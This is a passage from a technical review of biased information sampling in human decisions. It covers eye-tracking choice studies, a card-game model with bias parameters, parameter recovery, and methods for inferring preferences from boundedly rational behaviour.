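| Third | 4 | A rise of more than 2 | 0.008 |

Looking at either front-runner is worth about ten times as much as looking at the third snack. If she knew much less about the third snack, so that the shift in its estimate from one look had a standard deviation of 2, looking at it would be worth 0.167, more than looking at either front-runner. This is why Callaway and colleagues find it optimal to sample options whose estimated values are both high and uncertain. If there were no third snack, looking at either of the other two would be worth the same, so she would have no reason to prefer looking at the leader.

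The same reasoning does not justify looking at the leading option more than the runner-up when someone is equally unsure about both. So a shopper comparing ten laptops may be right to ignore eight of them, but she needs another reason to read only about her favourite.

Callaway and colleagues compared their model with two existing eye-tracking datasets. Participants had rated 70 snacks and then made 100 choices among those they liked, from pairs in one experiment and triples in the other. Computing the optimal policy exactly is impractical with three options, so the researchers approximated it by weighting several measures of the value of information, such as the gain from one more sample and the gain from learning everything. They fitted one set of five parameters to the even-numbered trials of both experiments and tested it on the odd-numbered ones.

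The model predicted the main differences between choices from two snacks and choices from three. With three snacks, people at first looked at the lowest-rated one about as often as expected by chance, then looked at it less and less. This suggests that they decided where to look using their developing estimates of the snacks' values, since any direct effect of the true values should have appeared from the start. With two snacks, the length of the first look hardly depended on how much the person liked the snack.

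The model predicted that people would choose between two snacks after only one look more often than they did, and that they would look more than they did in difficult choices among three. Callaway and colleagues also acknowledge that their data can't distinguish sampling the top two from a simpler rule, on which people look more at a snack the higher they currently estimate its value. Under the simpler rule, people would look more at the leader than at the runner-up, as in favourite-sampling, so the model's good fit in choices among three doesn't show that people lack the bias.

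Hunt and colleagues use foraging to offer a different explanation of why the bias could be rational. An animal more often has to accept or reject a single item of prey than choose between two, and they suggest that it may do well to approach the most promising item first and then decide whether to take it. A habit that works in that setting could carry over to card games, where it loses points. They propose testing this hypothesis in more naturalistic foraging tasks.

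Some tasks also give people a good reason to choose what they have looked at. Stewart, Ludwig and Schütz (2022), in *Humans represent the precision and utility of information acquired across fixations*, showed people five objects for a second and a half and asked them to pick two whose orientation they would prefer to report. People tended to pick objects they had looked at, and they reported those more accurately. Knowing more about an object made it a sensible pick in this task, but someone who saw only the eye movements and the picks might suspect favourite-sampling.

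### When looking makes an option seem better

In choices between snacks, people tend to pick the one they have looked at longer. Favourite-sampling would produce this pattern, but so would the reverse effect, in which looking at a snack makes it seem better. *Optimal policy for attention-modulated decisions explains human fixation behavior* (Jang, Sharma and Drugowitsch, 2021) derives such an effect from an optimal policy.

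In Jang and colleagues' model, a person choosing between two items receives evidence about both at once, but the evidence about the item she isn't looking at is noisier. At each moment she can choose an item, keep looking or switch her gaze, and both time and switching reduce her total reward. Jang and colleagues solved for the best policy by dynamic programming. Attention affects her choices through her prior belief that an average item is worth zero, never by adding directly to an item's value. Bayes' rule pulls her estimate of each item's value towards zero, and the pull is weaker for items she has looked at longer.

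For example, suppose two snacks are both worth 4 to her and her prior mean is 0. If the evidence has a weight of 0.8 for the snack she has examined well and 0.5 for the other, her estimates average 3.2 and 2, so she tends to take the one she examined well. If her prior mean were 4, both estimates would average 4 and she would favour neither. If the prior mean were 0 but both items were unpleasant and worth −4, her estimates would average −3.2 and −2, and she would lean towards the item she had looked at less. Jang and colleagues cite experiments in which people leaned this way when choosing between unpleasant items.

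Jang and colleagues compared the model with data from 39 people choosing between pairs of snacks. The model predicts a stronger link between looking and choosing when the snacks are more valuable and when the decision is quick. Both patterns appeared in the data, but only the effect of value remained statistically clear when the researchers analysed the two factors together. They chose parameters that reproduced the qualitative patterns, and they say the model does not give the best quantitative fit. For instance, people's response times fell roughly in a straight line as choices got easier, whereas the model's followed a curve.

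Whether this counts as rational depends on the prior. The experimenters had removed snacks that participants rated below zero, so the remaining snacks were better on average than a prior mean of zero implies. A person with that prior samples optimally given their belief, but the belief is too low. Jang and colleagues defend a prior mean of zero by pointing out that participants could give negative ratings earlier in the experiment. Callaway and colleagues fitted the prior mean to the data, and their best fit was about 58% of the snacks' actual average. With this less distorted prior, their model produced too weak a link between the last look and the choice when there were two snacks. With three snacks, it produced a strong link even with an accurate prior, because a snack with a high estimate is more likely both to be looked at again and to be chosen.

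### Evidence that people look for confirmation

The snack experiments recorded looking and choosing in a single process, so it is hard to tell which came first. *Humans actively sample evidence to support prior beliefs* avoids this problem by having people choose before they look again. In its first experiment, 28 people saw two patches of dots for 0.7 seconds each, picked the one they thought had more dots and rated their confidence. They then had four seconds to look again, switching between the patches as they liked, before making a second choice.

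The answer depends on the difference between the two patches, so the experimenters argue that people should have divided their time equally. Instead, people looked longer at the patch they had picked ($t$ = 7.28, where values above about 2 are unlikely by chance), and the imbalance grew with their confidence. People who favoured their first pick more strongly were also less likely to change their minds.

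Reviewers of the paper suggested that people could have a rational reason to look longer at the patch that seems to have more dots. Estimates of large numbers are noisier than estimates of small ones, so people are less sure about that patch, and looking at it longer could be the best way to improve the second choice. The reviewers proposed asking people to pick the patch with *fewer* dots, which is the same idea as the mirrored goals in the card game.

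The experimenters responded by reanalysing an earlier dataset that included both instructions. People looked longer at the patch they chose whether the goal was to find the most dots or the fewest, which is good evidence against the explanation from noise. However, people in that dataset chose only once, so their gaze may have settled on a patch as they were deciding to pick it. The two new experiments recorded gaze after a first choice, but they had no "fewest" condition. The number of dots in the chosen patch had no significant effect on the imbalance in either experiment, although it came close in the first ($p = 0.07$). The display also kept the first choice highlighted throughout, which may have drawn people's eyes to it.

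The second experiment used an eye tracker and tested 18 people in two sessions. In one, they looked wherever they liked, and their viewing was again biased towards the patch they had chosen ($t = 3.52$). In the other, the computer set the viewing times and, on two thirds of trials, showed one patch for three times as long as the other. The extra viewing time had no detectable effect on whether people changed their minds. The paper concludes that an imbalance in viewing time influences people's next decision only when they choose the evidence themselves.

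A simpler reading, which the reviewers also proposed, is that a person who privately feels sure of her first pick may both look at it more and pick it again, without the looking having any effect. When a computer sets the viewing times, they don't depend on how sure she feels, so the correlation disappears. The paper argues that, if this were right, looking at the first pick should also predict confidence in the second choice, which it says happened only in the first experiment. But it reports a clear positive relationship in both experiments, so this argument doesn't rule out the simpler reading.

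The computer-controlled session was also a strange comparison, because display time was a poor guide to what people were attending to. The editors noted that people spent much longer looking towards the patch that was displayed for less time, often at an empty space while the other patch was on screen. The study also did not show that the bias made people worse at the task. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the two sessions ($p = 0.14$), though 18 people are too few to exclude a modest difference.

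The experiments support the claim that people look more at what they have already picked. They provide weaker evidence about whether this looking changes later decisions, and they don't show that it does any harm.

### Information that people want for its own sake

An optimal sampler, in the sense used so far, seeks information only to improve a choice. Hunt and colleagues note that people and other animals will also act to learn about a coming reward even when knowing can't change it. Suppose someone will receive the sum of two randomly drawn prizes and may find out one of them early. If she only wanted to reduce her uncertainty about the total, she would ask about the more variable prize, whatever its average. People offered this choice often lean towards the more variable prize, but most also lean towards the one with the higher average. They may enjoy looking forward to good outcomes,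 and enjoy it more once an outcome is certain.

This explanation is harder to dismiss than tedium or a misremembered deck, because the mirrored goals don't rule it out. A player who enjoys good news about the row she is going to bet on would look at that row under both goals. With an 8 and a 4 showing in MULTIPLY SMALL, looking at the favourite earns her about 7 points less than looking at the other row, so the good news would have to be worth at least that much to her. If it is, she has a preference about what to look at, which an observer should keep separate from her preferences about the options.

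An experimenter can measure such a preference by selling people information they can't use. Artemov and Pan (2026) did this in a laboratory experiment with 180 people, reported in *Priority Transparency, Admission Chances, and Information Acquisition in School Choice*. School A paid 30 Australian dollars and school B paid 40 or 10 with equal probability. Without further information, somebody free to choose would take A. Learning what B pays would raise her payoff by 10 half the time, so the information is worth 5. It is worth 2.5 if she has only a 50% chance of being offered A, and nothing if she has no chance. Participants stated how much they would pay for the information at several chances of being offered A, including zero. The amount they would pay at zero measures their curiosity.

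Comparing these prices could separate curiosity from poor judgement. A constant liking for information would raise a person's price by the same amount at every chance, whereas misjudging the chances would make the price rise too steeply or too gently. Artemov and Pan report that people's decisions about learning were still not optimal when they were told their chances directly, partly because they responded to those chances incorrectly.

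People don't seem to have a general tendency to search too little. The card players bought too few cards, judged by points alone, but Artemov and Pan cite an earlier school-choice experiment by Chen and He in which people tended to search too much. A modeller who applied the card players' shortfall to parents choosing schools could therefore assume the parents search too little when they actually search too much.

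### Biased sampling and biased updating

If the laptop shopper starts with accurate prior beliefs and updates them correctly, selective reading can't make her systematically overrate A, because the reviews of A leave her estimate unchanged on average. It can still lead her to buy A too often, because she never discovers when B is worth 8. In Jang and colleagues' model, looking raises estimates on average only because the prior is too low.

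Biased updating is a different mistake, in which a person draws the wrong conclusion from the evidence she has. It can also cause biased sampling. In the model proposed in the dot-experiment paper, people treat their own first choice as additional evidence. Suppose a person's first look leaves her 60% sure that the left patch has more dots, so she picks it. She is right 80% of the time, so if she knew only that she had picked the left patch, she would be 80% sure. If she averages the two figures, she ends up 70% sure, although her choice contains no information beyond the look that led to it. In the model, this inflated confidence then makes her look more at the left patch.

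It is difficult to tell a bias in sampling from a bias in belief using choices alone, so it helps to ask people what they believe. After seeing a 2 on an AA trial in MULTIPLY BIG, a player should give row B a probability of 0.764. If she says 0.764 and then looks in the wrong place, the error is in her sampling. If she says 0.9 and stops, her search may be sensible given that belief. Hunt and colleagues did not collect such reports, but they recommend that future experiments separate the two biases.

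### A checklist of rival explanations

| Rival explanation | Observation that would tell it apart from favourite-sampling |
|---|---|
| Looking is costly, or people misunderstand the odds | Reverse the goal while keeping the information the same. Ordinary costs and mistaken beliefs leave the sampling unchanged, whereas favourite-sampling moves to the new favourite. |
| The favourite is the more informative option to examine | Make the other option more informative. A good sampler switches to it. |
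| People are sensibly comparing the front-runners | With three or more options, compare looks at the leader and the runner-up when people are equally unsure of both. A good sampler has no reason to prefer the leader. |
| Looking makes an option seem better | Record the favourite before people can look freely, then vary at random how long they see each option. |
| People enjoy the information itself | Offer it at a price when it can't affect the outcome. People who enjoy it will still pay. |
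| People misread the evidence | Give everyone the same evidence and compare their stated probabilities with the correct ones. |

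## Building a model of biased sampling and fitting it to behaviour

The optimal sampler can show that card players are biased, but it can't predict what they will do, because it never makes their mistakes. *Biased expectations about future choice options predict sequential economic decisions* makes the same point about tasks in which people decide whether to take an option or sample another one. An ideal observer uses the true facts of the experiment as its parameters, so it describes the computations that lead to accurate choices but doesn't explain where systematic errors come from. Inferring preferences from biased behaviour requires a model that makes the errors too, with parameters that set their size.

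Hunt and colleagues built such a model for the ADD and MULTIPLY conditions of the card game. It has four basic parameters, β1, β2, β3 and τ, and three more for the biases. Here τ serves the same purpose as the $\beta$ of the Boltzmann rule, which is distinct from β1, β2 and β3.

### Option values, uncertainty and the value of another card

After the first card, with value $x$, the model compares it with the average card, which is 5.5:

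$$V(A) = \beta_1 (x - 5.5), \qquad V(B) = \beta_1 (5.5 - x)$$

The parameter β1 sets how strongly a given card moves the player towards one row. When the goal is SMALL, the model first inverts the cards, so that a 10 counts as a 1 and a 9 as a 2, and a high number is always good news for its row. If the player then turns over a card in row B, with value $y$, the model compares the two cards with each other:

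$$V(A) = \beta_1 (x - y), \qquad V(B) = \beta_1 (y - x)$$

The next quantity, ω, measures how uncertain she is about which row to choose:

$$\omega = -\left(\frac{1}{1+\exp(V(B)-V(A))} - 0.5\right)^2$$

The fraction is the probability of choosing row A over row B under a Boltzmann rule with a rationality parameter of 1. If the rows look equally good, the fraction is 0.5 and ω is 0, its highest possible value. As one row pulls ahead, ω falls towards −0.25. The value of turning over another card depends on this uncertainty:

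$$V(\text{sample}) = \beta_2 + \beta_3\,\omega$$

β2 is the player's general readiness to buy cards. It also absorbs their price, because the model has no separate term for costs. β3 sets how quickly she loses interest in more cards as she becomes surer.

Finally, the model rescales the values of the available actions by τ and puts them into one softmax, also known as the Boltzmann rule. After the first card on an AA trial, there are three actions: choose row A, choose row B, or turn over the other card in row A. After the second card on an AB trial, there are four. In the app, players first decided whether to guess and then picked a row, but Hunt and colleagues assume that players who decide to guess already have a row in mind.

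In ADD BIG, suppose β1 = 0.4, β2 = 1 and β3 = 5, and τ leaves the values unchanged. After a 9, the rows are worth 1.4 and −1.4, ω is about −0.2, and another card is worth 0.02, so the player buys it with probability 0.19. After a 5, the rows are worth −0.2 and 0.2, she is much less sure, and she buys with probability 0.56. The model therefore reproduces the U shape in people's guessing. Hunt and colleagues report that the four-parameter version captures the main features of the data.

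However, it can't produce any of the three biases. In ADD SMALL, a 9 counts as a 2, so the two rows swap values and the probability of buying another card is still 0.19. It also can't produce a bias towards rejecting unsampled options, because in a softmax the ratio of $P(\text{choose A})$ to $P(\text{choose B})$ depends only on the values of those two actions. Adding a third action, either "sample A" or "sample B", doesn't change the ratio.

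### Three parameters for three biases

To capture the rejection of unsampled options, Hunt and colleagues add a bonus to the row that the player has no chance to look into. On AB trials, where only a card in row B is for sale, row A gains $\beta_4 x$. On AA trials, row B gains $5.5\,\beta_4$. A player who guesses is then more likely to pick the row that was not on offer, which is the same as being less likely to pick the row she declined to look at. With the values above and β4 = 0.05, a player who guesses after a 5 in ADD BIG chooses row A 46% of the time on AB trials and 34% on AA trials. (This gap is wider than the players' average, so that the effect is easy to see.)

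The bonus also changes how sure the player is, because ω depends on the gap between the rows. On AB trials this is enough to produce positive evidence approach. After a 9 in ADD BIG, row A is already ahead and the bonus widens its lead, so she is surer and more likely to guess. In ADD SMALL, row A is behind and the bonus narrows the gap, so she is less sure and more likely to keep looking.

On AA trials the bonus goes to row B, so the effect reverses. After a 9, it reduces row A's lead in ADD BIG, which makes the player less likely to guess, and increases row B's lead in ADD SMALL, which makes her more likely to guess. β4 alone thus predicts that people stop sooner after bad news about row A, but the players stopped sooner after good news about it.

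Hunt and colleagues correct this with a term that applies on AA trials only:

$$V(\text{sample A}) = \beta_2 + \beta_3\,\omega - \beta_5\, x$$

If β5 is positive, a good card in row A makes the player less inclined to look at that row again and more inclined to choose it. The following table gives the probability of guessing after a 9, using the same illustrative values as before.

| Trial type and bias parameters | ADD BIG (9 is good news) | ADD SMALL (9 is bad news) |
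|---|---|---|
| AB, β4 = 0.05 | 0.88 | 0.81 |
| AA, β4 = 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| AA, β4 = 0.05 and β5 = 0.1 | 0.91 | 0.88 |

β5 also accounts for another feature of the data, which is that people guessed more often on AA trials than on AB trials overall.

β4 and β5 combine awkwardly, because on AA trials β4 acts in the wrong direction and β5 has to outweigh it. The model therefore explains the stopping bias in two different ways, depending on which card is for sale. Hunt and colleagues acknowledge a related drawback, that each bias has its own parameter even though they believe all three have a common source.

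β4 also commits the model to a questionable cause, since it makes a row more attractive merely because its card is not for sale. To represent Hunt and colleagues' preferred explanation, that players already lean away from the row they decline, a modeller could drop the bonus and give each player a passing inclination towards one row, which raises both the value of choosing that row and the value of looking into it. Both versions predict that people reject the row they left unsampled, so a good fit for β4 is not evidence that unavailability itself has any effect.

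β6 produces favourite-sampling. It applies after the second card on AB trials:

$$V(\text{sample A}) = \beta_2 + \beta_3\,\omega + \beta_6 (x - y)$$

$$V(\text{sample B}) = \beta_2 + \beta_3\,\omega + \beta_6 (y - x)$$

### A worked case with a 7 and a 3

Suppose row A shows a 7 and row B a 3 in ADD BIG, and β6 is 0.05 on the softmax scale, meaning after any rescaling by τ. The terms with β2 and β3 are the same for both rows, so they cancel when we compare the two ways of sampling. What remains is 0.05 × 4 = 0.2 for the 7's row and −0.2 for the 3's row. The log-odds of sampling the 7's row are the difference, 2 × 0.05 × 4 = 0.4, and the probability is

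$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-0.4}} \approx 0.60$$

In ADD SMALL, the 7 counts as a 4 and the 3 as an 8. The difference between the cards is now −4, the log-odds are −0.4, and the player samples the 7's row with probability 0.40. These probabilities apply to players who turn over a third card. An optimal sampler forced to turn one over would be indifferent between the rows under both goals.

The same β6 also predicts the size of the bias for every other pair of cards, which allows a rough check against the sums in the data. If everyone had a β6 of 0.05, the ADD conditions would give a total of 11.5 for pairs at least 4 apart and 4.6 for closer pairs. The players' totals were 11.93 and 6.86. The model therefore predicts the bias well for pairs at least 4 apart but underestimates it for closer pairs. A β6 large enough to match the total for closer pairs would make the other total too high.

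One explanation is that people respond to which row is ahead as well as to how far ahead it is. Another is that players differ in how biased they are. If 36% of them had a β6 of 0.2 and the rest had no bias, the totals would be 11.9 and 6.2, both inside the 95% confidence intervals. In that case, an observer who assumed the average β6 for everyone would be wrong about every player.

In the MULTIPLY conditions, the row with the higher card is generally the more informative one to sample under both goals. A player who understood this would look in the higher row whether she wanted the bigger or the smaller product. No setting of the model's seven parameters reproduces that behaviour, because only β6 gives the two ways of sampling different values, and it reverses when the goal does. Adding a term that is based on the cards' printed values and keeps its sign when the goal changes would let a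 modeller estimate good sampling and favourite-sampling side by side.

### Fitting the model to group averages

Hunt and colleagues first fitted the model to the average behaviour of all players in each condition. For any set of parameters, the model predicts how often people will take each action after each card. They searched for the parameters that minimised the sum of squared differences between these predictions and the observed frequencies. This search can get stuck at values that are better than their neighbours but not the best overall, so they repeated it from 50 random starting points. They fitted ADD and MULTIPLY separately, and the first and second decisions separately.

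A model with more parameters always fits the data it was tuned on at least as well as a simpler version of itself. To check whether the bias parameters also improved predictions on new data, Hunt and colleagues compared the models with and without them using ten-fold cross-validation. They tuned both models on 90% of the data and measured the error on the remaining 10%, doing this ten times with a different tenth left out each time. The model with the bias parameters had the smaller error on the left-out data at both decisions, in both ADD and MULTIPLY.

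The cross-validation shows that the biases are not chance variation in the sample, though with more than three million decisions that was already unlikely. It doesn't test whether the equations have the right form, and the left-out players played the same game at the same prices. Since β2 absorbs the price of a card, a fit at 10 points doesn't predict what the same people would do if cards cost 5 or 20.

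Hunt and colleagues then fitted the model again with a mixed-effects analysis, which estimates each person's parameters and the distribution of those parameters in the population at the same time. It draws individual estimates towards the population average, most strongly where a person's own data say little. The method also estimates whether people with more of one bias tend to have more of another. All three correlations were positive:

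| Pair of biases | Parameters | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Rejecting unsampled options and positive evidence approach | β4, β5 | 0.21 |
| Positive evidence approach and favourite-sampling | β5, β6 | 0.12 |
| Rejecting unsampled options and favourite-sampling | β4, β6 | 0.06 |

With this many players, even a tiny correlation is distinguishable from zero, and Hunt and colleagues report $p < 0.0001$ for each. But the correlations are weak. At 0.21, one bias accounts for about 4% of the variation in the other, and at 0.06 it accounts for less than half a percent. An observer who knew that someone tends to reject unsampled options could therefore infer almost nothing about whether she samples her favourite.

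The largest of the three correlations may also be partly a product of the model's equations. On AA trials, a higher β5 offsets the effect of a higher β4 on stopping, so errors in the two estimates could be correlated even if the biases were unrelated. AB trials limit this problem because β5 doesn't apply there, but each person played only a few of them.

### What 22 trials can support

β6 depends mainly on the trials where a player has seen one card in each row and goes on to buy a third, and a play of 22 trials may contain only a handful of those.

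We can work out how little a handful reveals. If a player with a β6 of 0.05 makes $n$ choices between rows that show a 7 and a 3, the standard error of her estimated β6 is roughly

$$\frac{1}{8\sqrt{0.24\,n}}$$

where 8 is twice the gap between the cards and 0.24 is 0.6 × 0.4. After five such choices the standard error is 0.11, more than twice the bias itself. It takes about 100 choices to bring it down to 0.025. Pairs of cards that are further apart are more informative, but the conclusion is the same: one play can't tell a person who samples her favourite from a person who doesn't.

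More trials wouldn't help if two settings of the parameters produce the same behaviour. Suppose one player has β1 = 0.2, β2 = 1 and β3 = 20, with τ leaving the values unchanged, and another has β1 = 0.1, β2 = 0.5 and β3 = 33, with τ doubling every value. When they guess after the first card, they choose row A equally often. Their probabilities of buying another card differ by at most about two percentage points for any first card. An average over thousands of players could distinguish these two settings, but 22 trials from one person could not. If a researcher fitted the model to each player and reported that one attends twice as closely to card values, the difference would probably be meaningless.

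Parameter recovery is the standard way to find such problems before trusting a fit. For the card game it would go like this:

1. Pick several hundred combinations of the seven parameters, spread over the plausible range and including some with no bias.
2. For each combination, simulate a player on the same number of trials as the real ones, with the same mixture of goals and of AA and AB trials.
3. Fit the model to each simulated player with exactly the procedure used on people.
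4. Compare the fitted parameters with the true ones, and check whether the errors in different parameters are correlated.

Step 4 would show how much of the correlation between β4 and β5 the fitting procedure creates, because a researcher can draw the two parameters independently in the simulation and check whether the fitted values are correlated. It's also worth simulating players who follow a different model, such as an optimal sampler with a private cost per card, to see whether the fitted parameters indicate biases they don't have. Hunt and colleagues describe no such simulations for their parametric model. They published the raw data and analysis scripts and expected others to test more refined models, so anyone can run these checks.

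Even perfect recovery would show only that the procedure finds the right parameter values when the model is true, not that people follow the model.

### Learning the planning procedure with a neural network

Hunt and colleagues knew which three parameters to add because the mirrored goals had already revealed three biases. In most settings, nobody has a list of a person's biases. In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tried to work without such a list. They treat behaviour as the output of a planner, a procedure that takes a description of the world and a reward function and returns actions. They train a neural network to act as the planner, without specifying its biases in advance.

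This can't work without further assumptions, because for any reward function there is some planner that would produce the observed behaviour. Shah and colleagues assume that a person plans in the same way in sufficiently similar environments. They also assume either that the observer knows what the person wants in some of the tasks, or that the person is close to optimal.

If the observer knows some of the reward functions, the network first learns to plan like the person on the tasks with known rewards. The observer then freezes the network and adjusts the unknown reward functions by gradient descent until the network's behaviour matches the person's. If no rewards are known, the network first learns to imitate a simulated optimal planner, and the observer then adjusts the planner and the rewards together. This initial training is essential because a person who maximises a reward function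 behaves exactly like one who minimises its negative. When Shah and colleagues left it out, the inferred rewards were practically useless.

They tested this on simulated demonstrators moving through 14-by-14 grids, each with seven squares that carried a reward or a penalty. One demonstrator was optimal. Two discounted the future hyperbolically, so a nearby reward could tempt them away from a longer plan, and only one of them foresaw this. A myopic demonstrator planned only a few steps ahead. Another was overconfident that its moves would succeed, and the last was underconfident. Each of the six also had a noisy version that chose its moves by the Boltzmann rule.

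The score is the reward earned by planning optimally for the inferred reward function, as a percentage of the best possible. Averaging the published results over the six demonstrators of each kind gives the following:

| How the observer models the demonstrator | Without noise | With noise |
|---|---|---|
| Network that imitates an optimal planner | 87 | 47 |
| Network that imitates a Boltzmann-rational planner | 75 | 85 |
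| Learned planner, some rewards known | 87 | 92 |
| Learned planner, no rewards known | 87 | 86 |
| Exact planning calculation that assumes optimality | 96 | 48 |

Across all twelve demonstrators, both learned planners beat both fixed assumptions when every method used the same kind of network. But networks only approximate planning. For the optimal demonstrator, the exact calculation scored 98.1%, compared with 86% to 89% for the learned planners. Shah and colleagues conclude that the loss from approximation is much larger than the benefit of learning the biases.

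Their results support a narrower conclusion. The exact calculation does best only when the demonstrator makes no random errors, and it does very badly for most of the noisy demonstrators. The comparison doesn't include an exact calculation that allows for noise, which would be the natural alternative for studying people. For the six demonstrators without noise, the learned planners did no better than assuming optimality, even though five of the six had a systematic bias. Shah and colleagues suggest a reason: if a demonstrator eventually reaches the best square, an observer who assumes optimality can still work out where it is and do well. Wrongly assuming optimality may therefore have done too little harm in these tasks for them to show the benefit of learning a bias.

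All these demonstrators could see the whole grid, and none had to decide what to look at. In principle the card game suits the method with known rewards, because the observer knows from the points what players are trying to achieve. The observer could learn how people sample in the card game and use that to interpret choices where their preferences are unknown. But this works only if people sample information about laptops the same way they sample cards. Shah and colleagues make a similar assumption, which they call strong, and they expect people to have different biases in different kinds of task. They also trained their method on thousands of complete policies, each giving the demonstrator's action on every square, whereas a card player supplies 22 short trials.

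### Inferring a limit on computation

A more structured approach starts from a known method of reasoning and infers how long the person runs it. In *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets*, Jacob, Gupta and Andreas (2023) object that the Boltzmann rule bases an action's probability on its true value and ignores how hard that value is to work out. In their example, an agent prefers an orange star to a blue one, but heads to the blue star when the route to the orange one is hard to find. Boltzmann noise can't explain the switch, because the values of the two routes haven't changed.

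Jacob and colleagues suppose that the agent uses an anytime algorithm, one that can stop after any number of steps and still return an answer. The number of steps is the inference budget, $k$. The observer doesn't see $k$, so it averages over the possibilities:

$$P(a \mid s) = \sum_k p(k)\,\pi(a \mid s; R, k)$$

Here $\pi(a \mid s; R, k)$ is the probability of action $a$ in situation $s$ for an agent with reward function $R$ who stops after $k$ steps. The observer looks for the rewards and the distribution $p(k)$ that best explain the behaviour. Trying every value of $k$ up to 20 takes no longer than running the algorithm for 20 steps, because each step builds on the one before.

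In a recovery test, simulated agents followed the algorithm that the method assumes, looking 1, 2, 5, 10 or 20 moves ahead in a maze with five exits. The method recovered these planning budgets almost perfectly. It correctly predicted the agents' next move 44% of the time, compared with 20% for a Boltzmann model.

The method's advantage nearly disappeared on data from people. One dataset came from a game in which a speaker describes one of three colours so that a listener can pick it out. When Jacob and colleagues grouped the pairs by skill, the method identified the intended colour 84.0% of the time and the Boltzmann version 83.9%. When they grouped the rounds by difficulty, the method did slightly worse, at 82.7% against 83.5%. In chess it predicted 44.2% of moves, against 43.8% for an existing method that adjusts how the search explores. The budgets are mainly useful for interpretation.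 They rose with the strength of the chess player and with the time available per move, as we would expect if they measure how far people think ahead.

A budget could explain why card players buy too few cards. After a 2 and then a 10 on an AA trial in MULTIPLY BIG, the position is worth 19.8 points to a player who plans further purchases, but a player who considers only guessing would value it at 1.9. That player would therefore underestimate what the first purchase could lead to and sometimes stop too soon.

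But she would do so under both goals. Looking fewer steps ahead doesn't by itself favour the row a player is about to choose, so a budget can't replace β4, β5 or β6. The budget could contribute to a bias if people think about their favourite first and stop before reaching the alternative. In that case the bias comes from the order in which they consider the options, and a modeller would have to build that order into the algorithm before inferring the budget.

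### Automated searches for cognitive models

Recent work tries to combine the flexibility of a neural network with equations that a person can read. The most relevant study for sampling is *Interpretable abstractions of artificial neural networks predict behavior and neural activity*, co-written by Laurence Hunt. Its 20 participants uncovered dots to find the redder of two patches. As in the card game model, a softmax covers both sampling and choosing. The researchers wrote most of the model by hand, including fading memory for the patch out of view and a penalty for switching, and used a neural network to learn only the value people place on another look.

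They then used symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula that behaves like the network. It replaced 7,592 trainable numbers with two expressions. If $N_a$ is the number of dots revealed in the patch a person is looking at and $N_u$ the number in the other patch, the values of staying and switching are

$$\text{stay} = a + e^{-b\,N_a/N_u}, \qquad \text{switch} = c + e^{-d\,\log(2N_u)/N_a}$$

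where $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$ are fitted to each person, separately for first and later visits to a patch. As someone sees more of one patch, staying becomes less attractive and switching more so. The researchers conclude that people try to know about equally much about both options. The formulas predicted behaviour about as well as the network did. They also predicted the choices of 89 people in a different experiment, on repeated choices between two sources of points, better than a standard exploration rule.

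Neither formula includes how red a patch looks. The researchers found that the network did not need this information to value another look, so their model has no term corresponding to β6 in the card game. This is some evidence that favourite-sampling is not universal, but it comes from 20 people whose goal was always to find the reddest patch, and who had to remember the other patch while they looked at one. In the card game, turned cards stayed visible, so people did not have to remember them. A model of sampling fitted to one of these tasks would predict behaviour in the other poorly.

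The study also shows that a recovery check can catch parameters that no amount of data could separate. The researchers simulated four agents that valued information in different ways, and the network recovered each agent's function with a correlation above 0.95. They also noticed that $c$ and the cost of switching both add a constant to the value of switching, so they merged the two into one parameter.

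In *Discovering Structurally Plausible and Interpretable Cognitive Models with Large Language Models*, Kwon, Seo and Lee (2026) had a language model write the whole cognitive model. It generated candidates as short programs, and the researchers fitted each one to people's behaviour and gave the better ones back as examples for the next round. Each run tested 200 candidates. In tasks on planning, learning and memory, the best models predicted held-out participants better than standard models did, after a penalty for extra parameters. For learning and memory, runs that began with the standard model produced worse models on average than runs that began without one, which suggests that starting from an established theory can hinder the search.

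Kwon and colleagues did not test their method on an information-sampling task, but two of its safeguards would be useful for sampling data. One rejects any program that uses information a participant didn't have yet, including the choice it is supposed to predict. In the card game, a program could "predict" perfectly that the player had bought a third card by checking whether three card values were recorded for the trial. The other has the language model simplify any program whose parameters are strongly correlated across people or hardly vary between them. This could catch a case like the two card players with different parameters and nearly identical behaviour. It could also delete a real finding, because biases with a common cause would be correlated too, although the correlations between the card game's biases are probably too weak for that.

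A faster search for models also worsens the old problem of telling them apart. *Toward an automated science of the mind* (2026) warns that automated methods can produce distinct programs whose behaviour is indistinguishable. One response, described in *ATLAS* (2026), is to alternate between generating models and running the experiment on which their predictions differ most. So far, ATLAS has been used to study simulated agents that repeatedly choose between actions and receive rewards.

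For sampling, the card game's mirrored goals already make it possible to distinguish favourite-sampling from good sampling, because models of the two make similar predictions under MULTIPLY BIG and opposite ones under MULTIPLY SMALL.

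## How assuming a rational human distorts the inferred preferences

An observer who assumes that a person knew all the relevant facts can infer preferences the person doesn't have. The size of this error depends on what the person failed to look at, and is easy to calculate in a small constructed example.

### A constructed example with two options

Option A is worth 5 or 7 to a person, with equal probability. Option B is worth 1 to her if it turns out badly and θ if it turns out well, also with equal probability. The model assumes that she knows θ, which is part of her reward function, but the observer has to infer it. The true value of θ is 7. Before choosing, she may inspect one option, which reduces her reward by 0.2.

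| What she does | Expected payoff |
|---|---|
| Choose at once | 6 |
| Inspect A, then choose | 5.8 |
| Inspect B, then choose | 6.3 |

If she chooses at once, she takes A, which is worth 6 on average, while B is worth 4 on average. Inspecting A can't change her choice, because even a 5 is better than B's average of 4, so she would only lose the 0.2. Inspecting B lets her switch when B is worth 7. An optimal sampler therefore inspects B, while a favourite-sampler inspects A.

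When A is worth 5 and B has turned out well, B is better by 2, but the favourite-sampler doesn't know that. She sees the 5, expects 4 from B, and by the Boltzmann rule with $\beta = 1$ picks A with probability $1/(1+e^{-1})$, or about 0.73.

The observer knows that A is worth 5 and that B has turned out well, and is deciding whether θ is 7 or 3. The evidence from each choice depends on what the observer assumes the chooser knew. Positive numbers in the table favour the true value, 7.

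| Observer's assumption | P(A) if θ = 7 | P(A) if θ = 3 | Log-odds from a choice of A | Log-odds from a choice of B | Average per choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| She knew both values | 0.12 | 0.88 | −2.00 | +2.00 | −0.92 |
| She had seen only A | 0.73 | 0.95 | −0.26 | +1.74 | +0.27 |

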